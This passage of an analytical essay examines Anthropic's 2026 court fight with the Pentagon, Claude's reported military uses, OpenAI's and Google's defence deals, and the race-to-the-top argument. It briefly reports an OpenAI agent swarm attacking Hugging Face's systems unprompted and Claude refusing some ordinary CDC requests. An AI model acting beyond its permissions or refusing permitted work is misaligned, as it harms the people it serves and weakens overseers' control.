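Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies. She also held that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling does not require it to buy Claude or accept the two restrictions.

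Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, and had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. The uncertainty he describes gives the Pentagon good reason to change supplier, which Lin allowed, but does little to justify banning the supplier from the rest of the government.

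### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had passed the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors, so the word must imply ill intent. The majority took it to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). They took "deny", another verb in the definition, to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a supplier is a risk if it might control its product in a way that withholds some function from the government. The judges said they had no cause to doubt Anthropic's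 "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help it in court. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A model can be unhelpful at a bad moment without anyone deliberately disabling it, and there is a mild precedent. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used it by arrangement with partner companies. Anthropic worked with those partners to fix the problem, and Lin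 found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

This reasoning is too broad because it fits every AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas stressed the model's unpredictability at the hearing in May and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that AI models in general are opaque. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". If any supplier that trains its own models can meet the definition, the secretary's choice of which one to exclude will depend largely on which ones he trusts.

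The majority agreed that the US constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but held that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. They wrote that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". They also rejected the complaint about notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had declined on 3 June to change his mind, so the judges saw no sign that an earlier hearing would have helped. They accepted his decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

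Henderson argued that "manipulate" must refer to subversive and deceptive acts, because it is the more general verb at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not intend the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

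Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's history supports her, because the threats Congress described do not fit the majority's dictionary definition. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support, however, because it refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary", and judges usually assume that Congress chose different words for a reason.

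Because the laws differ, the two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition. But the courts did disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals judges found that the Pentagon had excluded it because of what it refused to sign. They differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and the ban on contractors, where the evidence of retaliation is strongest, while the appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

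### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to agree, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

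The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's federal business and its ordinary dealings with defence contractors. Appeals in both cases could last for years.

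### What the courts left open

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic lives up to its values. The appeals judges' remark about noble intentions was not a finding that Anthropic was sincere, because intentions made no difference under their reading of the law. The court record is more useful here than either ruling. It shows that Anthropic had the two restrictions in place before the dispute began and gave officials the same practical and moral reasons in private that it gave the public. That makes it hard to dismiss the restrictions as a publicity stunt. But people who think a safety-focused lab should do no military work can still find much to object to, because the record also shows that Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations.

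The charge of naivety is that Amodei should have expected Hegseth to act as he did, and a ruling on whether Hegseth broke the law does little to settle that. Hegseth had spelled out the threat on 24 February, including the loss of business with other agencies and with the Pentagon's partners, so Anthropic's leaders knew what they were risking when they refused two days later. They may still have misjudged how far he would go, or how much the courts would do to stop him.

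The dispute came closest to the charge of anti-democratic conduct when Hegseth spoke of a veto. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, so the company had no power to stop a military operation. Critics who think a supplier should not set such conditions at all could still object. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for insisting on them, but it did not hold that asking for them is wrong.

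## Does military work contradict the labs' stated values?

Anti-war critics think the fight over the two restrictions has made Anthropic look better than it deserves. Truthdig's *Why Anthropic’s Anti-War Rhetoric Is a Charade* called its stand against the Pentagon "pure theater" because the company had willingly supplied the armed forces before the dispute. Some of the evidence for this view comes from contracts and court filings, but the most serious allegations, about what Claude did in combat, come mostly from unnamed sources.

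### What Claude has done for the military

In November 2024 the data company Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. Palantir's platform could handle information up to the "secret" level. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. Palantir had already supplied data systems for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and critics attack it for its part in the US immigration crackdown. In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Nossel found it hard to imagine that Anthropic had not foreseen trouble.

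In their July 2025 contracts with the Pentagon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", advise officials on AI strategy, and join them in simulated exercises. One aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The Intercept reported these terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), drawing on more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted, which it had sued to obtain.

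Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, said the contracts cast some doubt on the limits the labs claim to have set. The phrase "autonomous systems" is too vague to prove much, since it could cover an unarmed drone, and Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. But the records show that the labs were selling the armed forces software and also helping them plan how to use AI.

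The first combat operation that reporters linked to Claude was the raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the forces had used Claude through Palantir, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the report in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. Fox News reported that Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

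Accounts also differ about what Anthropic did next. Axios reported that it had contacted Palantir to raise concerns about the raid. Anthropic replied that the two companies had discussed only usage policy questions about its "hard limits", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026). To an opponent of the raid, Anthropic's version makes the company look worse, because it suggests that Anthropic was checking its two restrictions and did not object to helping seize a foreign head of state. Nossel wrote, however, that some employees voiced alarm when they learned of Claude's role.

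The evidence is better for Iran, where there is little doubt that US forces used Claude. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Nossel noted that Anthropic's own legal complaint also mentioned the military's reliance on Claude in the attack.

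How US forces used Claude is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". A Washington Post story, carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), linked Claude to the first 24 hours of the war, when US forces struck 1,000 targets. They were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which includes Claude. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), two unnamed sources confirmed that Claude was used.

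According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley has said publicly that Maven merges radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggests which munitions to use. He was describing the whole system, but Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argued that Claude is an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. If so, "target identification" overstates Claude's role, although an interface that speeds up targeting still contributes to it.

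The worst known error of the war was a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change military intelligence apparently missed. No public evidence shows that Claude helped choose the school. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike, he said he did not know. Analysts working slowly from the same data might have made the same mistake, though they would have had more time to catch it.

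Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Anthropic did not give up national security work after the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, around April.

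### What Anthropic had said

Little of this contradicts what Anthropic's leaders had said about war. In Anthropic's 26 February statement refusing Hegseth's terms, Amodei wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He boasted that his company had been the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, and listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses there. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

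He had held such views for some time. Truthdig quoted a 2025 article in which he hoped for a "unipolar world" where only the United States and its allies had the most advanced models. Truthdig presented this as proof that the company's ethics are a sham, but also said Anthropic had "always been openly imperialist and pro-military". If Anthropic was open about this, it was not pretending to oppose war. A pacifist can fairly condemn Anthropic's values, but that is different from accusing the company of betraying them.

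The charge of contradiction is stronger when military work is compared with Anthropic's published usage policy. Nossel pointed out that the policy made only one exception for selected government bodies, for foreign intelligence analysis. All other bans remained, including those on the "design or use of weapons" and on "malicious cyber operations". Yet in its complaint against the Pentagon, Anthropic called its beliefs "fully compatible" with responsible military use of Claude, and gave offensive cyber operations as an example. A lawyer might argue that an authorised cyberattack is not malicious, but planning air strikes is much harder to reconcile with a ban on the use of weapons.

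Anyone who relied on that policy would have misunderstood what Claude did for the Pentagon. Carelessness may explain the mismatch, since Amodei described the military uses openly elsewhere. But a company that asks people to trust its published rules has to keep them accurate.

Anthropic also has difficulty reconciling its military work with one of its own principles. Amodei has said that it will support national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Taken literally, that exception rules out far more than the two uses Anthropic restricts. Some Democratic leaders in Congress called the attack on Iran illegal, and one could ask whether seizing a foreign president is something autocracies do. Yet Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. He could reasonably reply that elected governments should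 make those judgments, but then the principle rules out little beyond the two restricted uses, which is less than its wording suggests.

After the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, with a reported million new users a day, according to Nossel. Some of them probably thought Anthropic kept out of war. Anthropic had not told them so, but it benefited from the misunderstanding.

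### How much the two restrictions protect

Anthropic could not see or block what military users did with Claude. This helped its case before Judge Lin, but it makes the two restrictions weaker as safeguards. A contractual ban still has some force, because an official who ignored it would put the Pentagon in breach, and the Pentagon's own lawyers might object. But Anthropic could know little about how the military used Claude, as Amodei's answer about the school shows, and it would have needed a leak or a confession to discover a violation.

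The surveillance restriction protects only Americans. A non-American commenter on Anthropic's statement asked whether the company thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. Amodei had written that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. One argument for treating domestic and foreign surveillance differently is that a government can use what it learns about its own citizens to stay in power, while foreigners do not vote in its elections. But Anthropic's legal purpose refers to humanity, which a German or an Iranian might expect to include them.

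The restriction on autonomous weapons may also be temporary. Nossel thought it unclear whether Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons on principle or only because Claude was not yet good enough. Amodei was fairly clear that he opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving its reliability. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today", so a better model alone would not meet his objection, but he never promised to keep Claude out of them permanently.

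Anthropic's entry in a Pentagon contest suggests that it reads this restriction narrowly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that early in 2026, during the dispute, the company entered a $100 million competition for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. A summary on NDTV, *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, said the bid covered translating commands but not targeting or weapons decisions. The Pentagon did not select it. If the reports are right, the bid was compatible with the restriction, though it would surprise anyone who thought Anthropic rejected all work related to autonomous weapons.

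The most important gap in the rule against autonomous weapons is that it lets AI do most of the work of choosing targets. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave Scientific American the example of Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly drew up huge target lists for human operators to approve. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," he said, although such systems fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons. Responsible Statecraft reported that Israeli forces largely ignored Lavender's false positive rate of 10 per cent.

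Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people have no time to check. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, said AI now recommends targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought" (Fortune, 2026). The restriction would not have prevented the Minab strike, since Pentagon policy already requires people to select all targets. It also does not restrict the use that worries Asaro most.

Anthropic's two restrictions are weak safeguards, but they can still be sincere. Anthropic kept them even though it expected to lose a great deal of business by doing so, and it had never promised more than they cover. Its faults on military work are a misleading policy page and an overstated principle, which is much less than Truthdig alleges.

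### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, when the company quietly deleted the ban. Fortune (2024) reported that by October of that year OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a government contractor, hoping to win Pentagon work. On 27 February 2026, within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

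OpenAI defended the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits to existing rules. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, but the clause set no limit where neither did. On surveillance, the contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with current law. Amodei objected that current law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant.

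In addition to relying on the contract, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, where they could not power a weapon in the field, apply its own safety filters, and keep cleared staff involved. It also said that the contract fixed today's laws as the standard, even if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxed them. It claimed that these protections gave the deal more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. If the filters work as described, OpenAI can check how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic could not. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the copy that The Intercept obtained.

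In an internal memo dated 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safety layer "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies". He was right to criticize OpenAI's contract, which at that stage added little to the law. But he was less fair about the safety layer, since Anthropic also had no way to enforce its terms and depended on the Pentagon's word. He came close to blaming a rival for a fault his own company shared, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had insisted on explicit bans and lost its own contract over them.

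After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. This directly addresses Amodei's objection. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new terms. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for the Pentagon to collect data about Americans while looking for something else.

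The revision did not satisfy everyone at OpenAI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the update addressed them. But he thought people's safety should not depend on trusting the labs or the spy agencies, TechRadar reported. Employees wrote a protest letter, and at least one senior colleague resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

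A later disclosure raised doubts about OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that statement. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon said no active contract contains it. Both may be right, but neither had released the final text when the story appeared in September.

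OpenAI's founding aim of benefiting humanity is too vague for military work to contradict it. OpenAI changed its mind when it deleted the ban, and it made little effort to explain the change. The more serious fault came in February, when OpenAI assured the public that the deal could not enable mass surveillance, although the contract did not yet rule out the method Amodei had described. It corrected the contract within days, but under pressure. It deserves some credit for telling the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and asking it to offer every lab the same terms.

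### Google's broken pledge

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Palantir took over Maven and developed it into the system that later included Claude.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". On 28 April 2026 it confirmed a deal to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind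 the Pentagon.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked something lawful. He found no equivalent in the small portion of its contract that OpenAI had published.

More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They argued that Google had to reject all classified work to avoid association with such harms, because it cannot see what happens on classified networks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called it "shameful". Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that management had never clearly informed staff about the negotiations. Dozens of OpenAI and Google employees had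 also backed Anthropic's limits in a court brief, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*. But Google's leaders held firm this time, and told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military.

Google's reversal is a clearer broken promise than anything in Anthropic's military record. The 2018 pledge was specific, and Google made it in response to its own employees, some of whom stayed and built its AI with that assurance. But Google withdrew the pledge publicly more than a year before the classified deal, so it was not claiming one policy while following another. It now promises less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is less open to the charge of hypocrisy, even though its published terms give the Pentagon more freedom.

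One decision counts in Google's favour. It had advanced in the same drone swarm contest that Anthropic entered, but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Officially, it blamed a lack of resources. If Google had only wanted to look principled, it would have publicised the real reason, so the withdrawal is decent evidence that it still has some scruples, though the sacrifice was small for a company of its size.

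## Can a lab warn about powerful AI and still race to build it?

The oldest complaint against safety-focused labs is that they hurry to build what they warn about. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has an argument for both warning about powerful AI and building it. Anthropic is acting on its beliefs if that argument is sound, and is otherwise either mistaken or making excuses.

### The race-to-the-top argument

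Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on who builds the technology and how. Four premises lead from there to a company like Anthropic:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful lab at the frontier makes the outcome safer, through its own models and through its example.
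3. A lab needs frontier models of its own to do the best safety research and to influence rivals and governments.
4. Frontier models are so expensive that the lab must compete for customers and investors.

The gain in safety must also outweigh any harm the lab does by speeding up the race. Amodei admits there is some harm, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Would powerful AI arrive anyway?

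Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). So if Anthropic closed tomorrow, others would probably reach the same capabilities soon afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) similarly concludes that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish little else.

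That is a good reason to doubt that one lab can stop AI by leaving, but a poor reason to think the labs could not stop together. The belief that AI is coming anyway has also helped make it true. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, released in their later lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. Six years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. Each new lab was meant to be a safer alternative to the last, but also added another well-funded competitor to the field.

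### Has a careful lab made the others safer?

Amodei says the race to the top works partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers.

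There is some public evidence that Anthropic's safety policy influenced its rivals. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals would probably have written something anyway.

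Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. But it had its own reasons to invite scrutiny, because a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems that summer without being asked to.

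In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also thinks Anthropic's current models are plainly better behaved than OpenAI's.

CA23 is more sceptical about what Anthropic could do with a lead. It says the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then spend its lead on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But any plan for the leader to slow down at the dangerous moment depends on the size of its lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. A close race therefore supports Amodei's argument that AI is coming anyway, but it also leaves the leader little time to be careful.

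### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

OpenAI, not Anthropic, started the commercial race when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic already had a working version of Claude but had held it back, and it released Claude the following March.

Anthropic's later record is harder to defend. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

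Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up the race in three ways. It advanced the frontier itself, and it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's outputs. This is an insider's judgement, and it can't be tested, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

Favaro and Clark published figures on how far Claude speeds up Anthropic's own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat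 lower. A company working several times faster puts pressure on its rivals to keep up, so Anthropic has very likely affected the pace of AI development, though the size of that effect is a guess.

### Does safety work need frontier models and revenue?

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early outside account, says the company wanted to train large models because researchers do not understand deep learning well enough to solve alignment in theory, so the best way to learn is to experiment on current systems. Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain why he opposed slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive or plan well, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

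Recent events partly support him, since weak models could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But a lab can study powerful models without having the most powerful one. METR influences the industry without training any frontier models, and Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead. His reasoning supports staying near the frontier, which was Anthropic's earlier policy, more than it supports advancing the frontier.

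Few people dispute that frontier models need a great deal of money. But each generation costs more, so the same need can justify every new investor and every new product.

### An illustrative calculation

Whether a careful lab does more good than harm depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on them. Let *p* be the chance that the careful lab is in the lead when AI becomes dangerous. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which its leadership cuts the risk of catastrophe. If a rival leads instead, the careful lab's example still cuts the risk by *s* points. Its presence also makes the race faster, which adds *a* points either way. The net reduction in risk is

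*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *s* − *a*

| Assumption | *p* | *d* | *s* | *a* | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 points lower |
| The faster race does more harm | 40% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 points higher |
| The careful lab is less likely to lead | 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 points higher |
| Its care makes less difference | 40% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 points higher |

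A modest change to any one of three inputs turns a benefit into a harm. A lab's staff are also badly placed to estimate these inputs, because they have a strong motive to think well of their own care and their chances of winning. Three or more rivals may each believe they are the careful one, but they cannot all have a 40 per cent chance of leading.

The calculation also assumes that careful work can solve the problem in the time available. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critic recalls agreeing with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, that much depended on whether aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. A 15 per cent chance of that would matter a great deal to both of them, but Hatfield-Dodds put the chance nearer 5 per cent.

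Suppose that in this hard case no lab's care reduces the risk, and a faster race adds six points to it by making a long pause harder to agree on. If the hard case doesn't hold, the starting case applies, and the careful lab cuts the risk by 0.6 points. With a 5 per cent chance of the hard case, the careful lab cuts the risk by 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 6, or about 0.3 points. With a 15 per cent chance, it adds about 0.4 points. Two people who differ only on how likely the hard case is could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

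Mowshowitz reached a similar view without the arithmetic. He wrote that Anthropic looks good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that "things look rather grim for everyone" if they are well beyond those methods.

### What Coxon and Soares object to

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected this bet when he resigned in September. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that 100 million people saw his posts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

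Two senior colleagues partly confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees with more seniority were more concerned. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

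This testimony counts against the most serious charge of hypocrisy, because it suggests that people at Anthropic believe what they say about the danger. Coxon instead accuses them of recklessness, which may be worse. Hubinger's admission also weakens the second premise where it matters most, because a careful lab is less reassuring if its own head of alignment science cannot say how it would make the most dangerous systems safe.

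Nate Soares questioned Amodei's candour as well as his conduct. He described a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If that account is fair, Amodei told the public less on television than Hubinger had in writing.

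Soares's rule that a lab taking this risk must do everything possible to change the circumstances is a very high standard that no company meets. But he has identified a weakness in Anthropic's record, and its June paper makes that weakness clearer. Favaro and Clark wrote that a real pause would need ways to verify that other labs had stopped, and that comparable systems for arms control took decades to build. "We don't have that long," they added. Anthropic was founded in 2021 on the belief that powerful AI was coming, so it had good reason to start on this much earlier. Amodei's point about weak models explains why he did not want to slow down in 2023, but not why Anthropic waited until 2026 to work on the means of slowing down.

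### Taking money from the Gulf

In July 2025 *WIRED* reported on a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's funding round that September.

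Amodei had long argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, so taking autocrats' money is in tension with his public position. He was willing to accept purely financial investment but still opposed large computing centres in the Gulf, because they would give governments there power over AI itself. This distinction is reasonable, since a minority shareholder cannot shut down a data centre as a host government could. But he acknowledged that investors gain some influence when a company hopes they will invest again.

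He expected accusations of hypocrisy, and they are partly fair. He weighed the downsides honestly, but in a private message to employees that became public through a leak. The episode also shows how the need for revenue affects a lab's decisions. Anthropic had reportedly turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, but a year later it had changed its mind about Gulf money because of the expense of staying in the race.

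### Selling a product that may cost people their jobs

In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made the charge about employment. Amodei had told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. In January 2026 he predicted an "unusually painful" shock. Rutter wrote that Anthropic still kept selling the technology and did not make its growth depend on the retraining, income support and taxes on AI companies that Amodei said people would need. He concluded that Anthropic could not claim moral authority over military uses of Claude either.

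That last step does not follow, because a company may be careless about jobs and still be right that Claude is too unreliable to control weapons. Amodei's forecast was not a promise, and he has called for taxes that would fall on his company. Rutter concedes that carrying on "may be the only rational commercial choice" in such a competitive market.

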